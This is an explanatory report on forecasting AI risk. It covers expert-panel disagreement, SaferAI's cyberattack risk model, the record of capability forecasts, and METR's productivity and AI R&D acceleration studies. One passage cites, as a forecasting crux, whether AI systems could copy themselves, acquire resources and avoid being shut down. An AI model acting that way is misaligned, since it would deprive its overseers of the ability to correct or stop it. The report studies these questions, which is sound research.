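Multiplying the success probabilities of an attack's steps is only correct if one failed step ends the attack. Real attackers can often try something else. Analysts can add a "leak" term to a risk model to account for routes to success they haven't listed, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If attackers had a 10% chance of getting around each failed step, the baseline success rate would rise from 6.4% to 8.9%.

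Dividing an attack into narrower steps can leave out some of the routes an attacker might take. An expert who judges a broad step, such as getting into the network, can allow for unlisted routes without naming them, but a narrow question about one technique excludes them. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the narrow steps, and the product of their estimates is then for an attack that none of them had in mind. However, broad questions require experts to weigh many things at once, and narrow steps are easier to match to benchmark tasks. SaferAI's rule of thumb is to keep dividing until an expert can estimate each step.

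The steps also depend on one another. Suppose an attack has nine steps, and each succeeds 80% of the time at the half of companies with poor defences and 20% of the time at the half with good defences. Each step then has an average success rate of 50% across all companies. Multiplying the nine averages gives 0.2%, but the true success rate for the whole attack is 6.7%, and almost all the successes are at poorly defended companies. An attacker who has completed eight steps is almost certainly inside one of those companies, so the ninth step has about an 80% chance of succeeding.

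SaferAI tries to avoid this problem by asking experts to assume that the attacker has already succeeded at the previous step. This is hard to imagine, and if an expert slips back into thinking about a typical company, the estimated probability of the whole attack will be too low.

The four main quantities are also linked. If AI doubles the success rate, and the better odds attract 50% more criminal groups, annual harm triples. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't represent this link. An expert could allow for it when estimating the number of attackers, but only by guessing what the success rate will be.

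Other simplifications raise the estimate. The model assumes that criminals have full use of the AI system despite its safeguards, and it doesn't include new defences, some of which may also use AI. There is no reason to expect these simplifications to cancel out the ones that lower the estimate.

The formula is least useful for attacks that don't happen yet. If amateurs never attack well-protected industrial plants today, the baseline is zero attackers, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. A panel would have to estimate the new number without a past record.

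### Estimates that age

AI models have improved quickly on the benchmarks behind these estimates. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 exercises that Anthropic ran. The best BountyBench result they used was only 12.5%. Their estimates for "current" AI describe those systems, and perhaps weaker ones. They placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the level of a 45-minute Cybench exercise but used the human panel's answers for an 11-minute one, because that was the closest easier exercise the panel had seen.

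The panel's estimates for a model that solves the whole benchmark are probably a better guide to the models of late 2026, but the pilot's two groups disagreed most on these estimates. Once models solve a whole benchmark, the curve has no further points, so it gives the same estimate for every stronger model. The organisers then need a harder benchmark and a new round of elicitation.

The break-ins during Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests in 2026 are somewhat relevant to the pilot's dispute, because Cybench uses the same type of exercise. They are evidence against the idea that such skills work only on artificial puzzles. But group B also doubted that criminals could use a model well enough to run a whole operation, and Anthropic's tests involved no criminals. The incidents also don't show how many groups will attack, how often, or how much damage they will do.

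Records of real crime could test more of the model. Murray and colleagues say that yearly figures showing no change would be strong evidence against a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. A smaller rise would be hard to detect. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025. Even if AI had raised costs by half over the same period, other factors could have lowered them enough to produce that fall.

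The baseline also becomes harder to update as more criminals use AI. Most of the data behind SaferAI's figures come from the two or three years before such use became widespread. Newer records would improve the estimates of ransom payments and the number of gangs, but they would already include some of AI's effect. An analyst who put 2026 figures into the baseline and then applied the panel's full uplift would count that effect twice.

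## Why do panels disagree so much about AI catastrophe?

Panels' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from about 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5. Panels that estimate ransomware losses can start from records of past attacks, but these panels have nothing similar to count because no AI system has yet caused a disaster that killed a million people. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about AI, and part comes from the panels answering questions about different events and the organisers summarising the answers in different ways.

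*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study led from MIT, produced some of the highest figures. It recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries and surveyed them three times between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 categories of risk, including fraud, environmental harm and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Panellists rated only categories in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

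For each category of risk, panellists spread 100 points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Putting 10 points on "catastrophic" meant giving a 10% chance of catastrophe from that risk within five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" future, in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a future in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

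Under business as usual, the panel's mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 categories. For dangerous capabilities it was 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. Under pragmatic efforts, the estimate for dangerous capabilities was 12%, and no category was below 5%.

The interval is a confidence interval for the panel's mean answer of 21.5%, not a range for the true chance of a catastrophe. Its width also shows roughly how much the specialists disagreed. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities answered, their answers had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Since no answer can be below zero, a spread that large means that some people answered far above the mean and many well below it. For example, if three quarters of a panel answered 7% and one quarter answered 65%, the mean would be the same and the spread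 almost the same, although most members would think a catastrophe unlikely.

Between rounds, panellists saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymous comments, some with an AI-generated summary. The organisers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Saeri and colleagues have released their data, but the paper gives only the final severity estimates, so it doesn't show how much they changed between rounds. Even in the final round, panellists disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic level.

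### How much turns on the word "or"

In this study, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The full scale covers ten kinds of harm. If a risk could cause several of them, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, required panellists to use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

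Suppose a panellist gives a risk a 1% chance of killing a million people, a 12% chance of costing $100 billion and an 8% chance of causing intangible harm on that scale. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99 × 0.88 × 0.92, or about 20%. A colleague who sees a 20% chance of a million deaths and no chance of the other two harms would give the same answer. Readers of the published figure can't tell these forecasts apart, though a government would prepare for them very differently.

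Press coverage can blur the distinction between AI gaining a dangerous capability and AI causing harm. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20% chance that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people. The panel did not give a separate probability for deaths.

The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion every year. Losses from ordinary crime may reach even the higher threshold. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, or about $100 billion over five years at that rate. AI is responsible for only part of those losses, but the figure covers only crimes reported to one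 country's police. The survey asked how likely each level of harm was to occur over five years, so a panellist could reasonably have added up many small losses instead of imagining one disaster.

Unemployment raises the same problem. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who called the question severely flawed. The panellist argued that if AI puts 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 a year out of work for a year, the damage exceeds $1 million, which is enough for the "substantial" level. By the same arithmetic, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe even if everyone else gained more than those workers lost.

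Another panellist asked whether harm meant everything that goes wrong when people use AI, or only what wouldn't have gone wrong without it. Their example was a formula that overestimates the kidney function of some patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get, the formula may not have made them worse off. Two experts who agree on every fact could answer differently because one counts total harm and the other counts net harm.

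### From five risks to one probability

It's tempting to combine the categories into one chance of catastrophe. The five with the highest average severity had these chances under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% |
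| False information | 12.8% |

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much these risks overlap. If the other four cause a catastrophe only in futures where dangerous capabilities also cause one, the combined chance is just 21.5%. If no two of them ever cause a catastrophe in the same future, the chances add up to 89.9%. If they are independent, the combined chance is

1 − (0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872) = 63%.

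Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the panel for the combined chance of at least one AI catastrophe, and the separate answers are compatible with any figure from 21.5% to 89.9%. The researchers warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap by definition. The researchers note that AI helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers release unsafe systems, would often do damage through one of the other risks. The combined chance is therefore probably below 63%, but we can't tell from the survey how far below. Asking directly for the chance of any AI catastrophe would have been more useful than estimating it from the separate answers.

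### What other panels were asked

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and technologists. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

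Those three numbers differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. A constant risk of about 1 in 1,500 per year would give 0.3% by 2030, 1.6% by 2050 and 4.9% by 2100.

Respondents in the same wave also forecast a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave it 70%, and the public gave it 35%.

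The institute had used the 10% threshold before, in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 from such tournaments, but point out that the threshold there was about 800 million deaths, while theirs is one million. They also cite the tournament's estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century.

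AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. AI Impacts had emailed nearly 20,000 researchers. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them.

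| Event | Horizon | Panel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities alone, with no new safeguards | 2030 | MIT-led Delphi study | 21.5% (mean) |
| The same, with pragmatic safeguards | 2030 | MIT-led Delphi study | 12% (mean) |
| An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Longitudinal panel, experts | 62% (median) |
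| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | Longitudinal panel, experts | 0.3% (median) |
| The same | 2050 | Longitudinal panel, experts | 2% (median) |
| The same | 2100 | Longitudinal panel, experts | 5% (median) |
| A catastrophe with about 800 million deaths | 2030 | Forecasting tournaments | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Persuasion tournament | About 3% |
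| Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | No date | AI Impacts survey | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) |

### Different events or different beliefs?

The Delphi study's 21.5% is about 70 times the longitudinal panel's 0.3% for the same period, but the longitudinal panel's other answers suggest that the difference in definitions could explain much of this gap. Its experts gave a 62% chance of the smaller disaster by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives about 16%, though this figure is rough because the median respondent may differ between the two questions. That is not far from the Delphi study's 21.5%, and more than 50 times the 0.3% that the same experts gave for the death of a tenth of humanity.

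The two panels may disagree much less than their headline figures suggest, but they probably still disagree somewhat. The 16% is the lower figure even though it covers AI-driven events of every kind and counts an accident with 50 deaths. The 21.5% is for one category out of 24 and requires a million deaths unless the event meets another threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

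The assumptions about safeguards also differ. The 21.5% applies only if nobody adds new ones. A panellist who gave 21.5% without new safeguards and 12% with them, and who thought both cases equally likely, would give about 17% if the question didn't specify whether safeguards would be added.

The choice of average matters too. The Delphi study reports means, and the longitudinal panel reports medians. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was almost twice the median because a minority gave very high answers, with 26% of respondents putting the chance at 25% or more. Medians can also be misleading, because people favor round numbers and a few changed answers can move the median from one round number to another. AI Impacts' median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but only 51% of the 2024 respondents answered 10% or more. If two in a hundred had answered below 10% instead, the median would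 have been below 10%.

Some of the remaining differences look more like differences of belief. The longitudinal panel's 0.3% and the lowest tournament estimate of 0.01% both concern deaths on the same scale by the same year, but the first is 30 times the second. Several years of rapid AI progress separate the forecasts, so the gap may partly reflect people changing their minds. According to the longitudinal panel's 2025 white paper, about half of the variation within the panel came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

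### Two dates for the end of human work

The AI Impacts survey is a clearer test of wording because both of its questions went to the same population at the same time. Some participants estimated when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls "high-level machine intelligence". Others estimated when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation, which it calls "full automation of labour".

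The researchers gave tasks a 50% chance of being automated by 2042, and occupations a 50% chance by 2098. These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

Both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers will adopt, so slow adoption doesn't explain the 56-year gap. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers say it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and framing may contribute. The word "task" may make people think of well-defined assignments such as translating a page, while "occupation" may make them think of a surgeon or a head teacher and the trust and responsibility those jobs involve.

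The gap is also much larger than the changes that make headlines. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the forecast date for tasks moved five years closer, from 2047 to 2042. Swapping one question for the other moves the date eleven times as far. People can therefore cite the same survey to argue that full automation is near or that it is remote.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the earlier date, which comes from the question about tasks, has been reported far more widely. It combines both sets of answers into a single estimate, which makes it harder to choose the date that suits an argument. But the combined estimate doesn't show which question the researchers understood better, and a date halfway between 2042 and 2098 might not represent what anyone believes.

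No similar experiment covers all the catastrophe questions in the table. Still, if researchers can answer two logically close questions so differently, a gap between 5% and 10% on differently worded questions is weak evidence that two panels disagree.

### When sceptics and worried experts exchanged arguments

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute project to find out what disagreement remains when everyone answers the same question. The institute paid 22 people with opposing views to work through their differences over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The worried participants were all specialists in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters.

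The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, a ratio of about 170 to 1. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. Both groups had the same written definition, so a difference in wording can't explain this gap, as it could the one between the Delphi study and the longitudinal panel, although people may still have interpreted the definition differently.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the definition of catastrophe explained the disagreement by asking a simpler question, the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics' answer was about eight times as high as before, and the ratio between the groups fell to 32 to 1. The definition had therefore mattered to some extent, but the groups still differed by 31 percentage points.

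The longitudinal panel's forecasts suggest that different expectations about the speed of AI progress would explain only a small part of such a gap. Its experts gave a 2% chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Those forecasts differ by a factor of five, far less than 32 or 170.

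The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They focused on questions that would be settled by 2030, such as whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that settling one of the best questions would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

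Shared evidence may not bring experts together. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% and thinks a crux has a 60% chance of coming true. The expert would move to 24% if it does and 14% if it doesn't. A sceptic starts at 0.12%, gives the crux a 10% chance, and would move to 0.75% or 0.05%. Both are updating consistently, because each person's possible new estimates, weighted by how likely that person thinks they are, average out to the old one. If the crux comes true, both become more worried, but the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 23. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 14 points, but the worried expert's estimate goes from about 167 times the sceptic's to 280 times.

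The groups disagreed mostly about what happens after 2030 and about broader matters of outlook, such as how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. They were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a median probability of 30%, and the worried group gave it 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore think AI could eventually do enormous harm, but they don't expect it to destroy humanity this century.

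## How accurate have expert estimates of AI capability been?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about the next few years as well as about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results for 38 of the 172 questions.

Four of these questions were about how well AI would do on hard tests. Three covered MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). Language models scored much higher on all three than participants had expected. The fourth was about winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

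| What happened | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| The QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better, but it's hard to say by how much, because the four results are related and may provide little more evidence than one. If the results were independent, the probability of all four would be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, based on the superforecasters' estimates, and about 1 in 500 based on the specialists', a ratio of 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. But progress in language models lifted the results on all four tests. In the extreme case, where a single advance brings about all four, their combined probability is that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters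 and 8.6% for the specialists, a ratio of less than 4 to 1.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change scores well on such questions until one of the events happens. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't clearly beat the rule that the trend would continue.

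Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on existential risk, so the results don't help us choose between the worried and the sceptical forecasters.

### Are benchmark forecasts getting better?

Forecasters had already made the same mistake on MATH and MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the first year's true scores on these tests fell in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions.

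Participants in another tournament that Open Philanthropy analyzed also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though chance could explain that error.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast was about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It was fairly close on two tests of computer use and software repair, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises that SaferAI used in its pilot study.

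Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the Cybench error. Some forecasters based their estimates on the difficulty of the exercises instead of extending the existing trend. Many also overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to report high scores on a hacking test. A forecaster who judged the models' abilities perfectly would still have been wrong if they misjudged what companies would publish. This problem is worse for incident counts, because a company has more reason to keep quiet about a break-in than about a good test score.

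Accuracy also depends on how long before the outcome a forecast is made. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 75 people predicted the best MATH score before 2025. According to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), the community's median was 95.1%, with an interquartile range of 92.9% to 97.1%, and the result was 94.8%. But participants could revise their forecasts until the question closed, three years after it opened, when they could already see most of the progress they had been asked to predict.

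### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a study the institute published in 2025. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They also estimated how that risk would change if language models reached certain capabilities.

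Most of the experts surveyed in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* expected that models would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. Tests in 2025 found that OpenAI's o3 already had, so the forecast was at least five years too late. The median expert put the baseline biorisk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models reached several capabilities, including this one.

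The experts' estimate of the risk may still be below 1.5%, because that figure assumed several capabilities and the virology test measures only one of them. An early pass could also mean either that the model is unusually able or that the test is a poor guide to practical skill. An expert who expected a model to pass in 2032 but saw one pass in 2025 might decide that the test measures less practical skill than it seemed to. That expert could keep an estimate well below 1.5% without contradicting the earlier answer, which may have assumed that a model able to pass would also be able to do much else.

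Active Site, a research group, tested practical help more directly in a randomised trial of how much language models improve people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares predictions about the trial with its mid-2025 results. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, which suggests that the models had helped less than forecasters had expected.

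These findings affect the risk estimate in opposite directions. Models passed a difficult written test years early, but the trial made forecasters a little less worried. The forecasters also judged that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double, though there is no outcome to check this against. They evidently thought that a lack of laboratory skill was one of several obstacles.

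### Developers who thought they had saved time

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran one of the clearest tests of AI's practical benefit. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

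The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Instead, the developers took 19% longer with AI.

After finishing the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, when it had actually slowed them down. They misjudged the effect on their own work, probably because nobody can do the same task for the first time twice and compare. A panel that asks practitioners how much AI helps attackers could run into the same problem. An expert may have seen AI speed up part of an attack without knowing how long the whole attack would have taken otherwise.

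The result comes from only 16 people working on code they knew very well, so it is weak evidence about beginners. The study also tested only the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) published a follow-up with later tools in February. Developers who returned from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

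Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks AI probably did speed up developers by late 2025, perhaps by much more than these estimates. Some developers and tasks never entered the experiment, and AI may have been most useful for those. Suppose AI halves the working time of five developers and makes no difference to another five. The average saving is 25%. If four of the five who benefit refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI, the average among the remaining six falls to about 8%.

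The follow-up makes the original forecasts look better. The returning developers' estimated saving of 18% isn't far from the 24% they had predicted for the tools of early 2025, so they may have been right about where the technology was heading but roughly a year early. Being a year early can still be a serious error for an organisation making decisions that year.

People continue to report much larger gains. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time per task. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down around that time, although it involved different people and measured time rather than value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup, and METR suspects this is because they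 remembered the earlier gap between perceived and measured effects.

### The first answers from the longitudinal panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025, and many of its forecasts are for 2030 or later, so it has a shorter record. One of its questions already has an answer. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous mathematical questions. The panel's 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered between August 18 and September 15, 2025. In November 2026, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems.

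The proof counts in favour of panellists who expected rapid progress, but only in proportion to how much their forecasts differed from the others'. If one panellist gave a 20% chance of success by the end of 2026 and another gave 5%, the result favours the first by 4 to 1. The second might still have thought AI would probably succeed eventually. Someone who gave a 50% chance by the end of 2040, spread evenly over time, would have given only about 4% by the end of 2026. The proof is evidence that this person expected success too late, but it doesn't show whether they would be equally wrong about jobs, medicine or crime.

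Researchers also ask the panel some questions more than once, to see how opinions change before the outcome is known. In the eighth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists updated their 2025 forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040. Such changes don't test the forecasts' accuracy. But if a panel revised its forecasts in the same direction wave after wave, it would suggest the panel was reacting too slowly, because people who use all their information shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds.

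The same wave included a question about near-term progress on METR's time horizon, the task length, in human working time, beyond which AI systems usually fail. The result will be measured within a few years at most. But this is another capability question, and its result will probably depend on the same advances as those of the benchmark questions.

### How fast is Anthropic's research moving?

Forecasters have long disagreed about whether AI would speed up the development of better AI, and METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 investigating whether it was. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

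The most directly measured part of this estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval doesn't cover every reasonable way of analysing the scores. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

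METR's researchers used judgement to get from the index to the headline figure. They weighed internal data, about 15 interviews and their doubts about the benchmarks, and disagreed before most of them settled on a figure of about two. They were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that guess is right and the pace has gone from 1 to 2, it would be about 1.2 without AI.

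In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because employees had put little effort into them and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report.

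Even if the employees are right that AI makes their work 12 times faster, the company could still be moving only twice as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and researchers spend 45 of them waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up. If AI makes the other 55 days of work 12 times faster, the project takes 45 + 55/12, or about 50 days. But the same doubling could occur if employees exaggerated their gains and had fewer delays, so it doesn't confirm the figure of 12.

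METR made its expert judgement with unusually good access to data, but outsiders can't fully check its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster.

If METR is right, some well-informed people underestimated the acceleration in AI R&D. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

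Whether a larger acceleration will happen is still an open question. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters whether AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean three times the old pace for two years. A rough doubling at one company doesn't answer that question, because it is a smaller increase and on a different measure.

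### Do the errors run one way?

These cases suggest that experts underestimate what AI can do on tests and overestimate its effect in practice. On the tournament's climate questions, participants similarly overestimated how quickly promising technologies would become cheap or widespread.

| Quantity | Central forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg (specialists), $4.50 (superforecasters) | $7.50 per kg |
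| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes (specialists), 0.32 million (superforecasters) | 0.01 million tonnes |
| Best MATH score before 2025 | 95.1% (middle half 92.9% to 97.1%) | 94.8% |
| Change in developers' time with early-2025 AI | −24% (developers), −39% (economists), −38% (machine-learning experts) | +19% |
| Speed-up of AI progress, 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times (Greenblatt) | About 2 times at Anthropic (METR's judgement, plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

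One plausible reason for the pattern is that benchmark questions usually ask for the best score any system reaches, so one success anywhere is enough. If ten companies each have an independent 20% chance of reaching a score, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Forecasters who think about a typical company will therefore guess too low. Practical effects, by contrast, are usually averages over many people, including those who use the tool badly or spend more time checking its work than it saves them.

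But the evidence for the pattern is thin. Forecasters did well on most of the 2025 benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, so they may have learned from their earlier mistakes. People underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, which is a practical effect, though METR measured it partly with benchmarks. The main evidence of overestimation comes from one trial with 16 developers, and its follow-up suggests the gap later shrank.

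There is also less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because the MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Olympiad, virology and Cybench results all depended on better language models. Even six independent errors in the same direction would be much weaker evidence if researchers noticed these cases because they were surprising. A fair test would need questions chosen in advance from several fields and years, with the unsurprising results included.

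### From a capability to a count of incidents

An analyst who knew that capability forecasts tend to be low would still not know how to correct an incident rate, because a panel can also misjudge how well criminals will use the models. Suppose a panel expects ten AI-assisted break-ins a year. If underestimating the models' abilities halved its answer and overestimating how well criminals would use them doubled it, the errors cancel and ten is right. If the first error instead divided the answer by four and the second multiplied it by 1.5, the right answer is about 27. The record is too small to show which of these corrections is better, or whether errors in forecasts about criminals resemble those in forecasts about mathematics tests.

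How a test score translates into real attacks can also matter more than the score itself. In SaferAI's pilot, the panel's estimate for one step of an attack was at most about twice as high for a model that could solve all of Cybench as for the models of the time. Badly underestimating progress on Cybench would therefore have made the estimate for that step wrong by a factor of about two at most. Estimates of the number of attackers and attempts could be wrong by much more, and none of the resolved AI forecasts tests how well experts estimate those numbers.

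METR's work on Anthropic also shows that a capability and its danger can change independently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An expert could therefore have correctly predicted when the models would cross the threshold and still have been wrong about the harm.

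Forecasts of harm need their own track record, which will be slow to build for the most serious incidents. Analysts could start by scoring forecasts of common, less serious harms, such as attempted fraud, which happen often enough in a year to distinguish a good estimate from a bad one. Good results would justify more confidence in estimates of similar crimes, but would do much less to support estimates of an epidemic.

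## What is lost when panellists share training or biases?

Averaging a panel's answers reduces error because some experts guess too high and others too low, and their errors partly cancel. It helps much less when most of them err in the same direction, as forecasters did on the MATH and MMLU tests. The benefit shrinks as the experts' errors become more strongly correlated.

Suppose each of *n* experts makes an error with variance *s*², and the errors of every pair have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the experts' total error equals *n* variances of *s*² plus *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the panel's mean:

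*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

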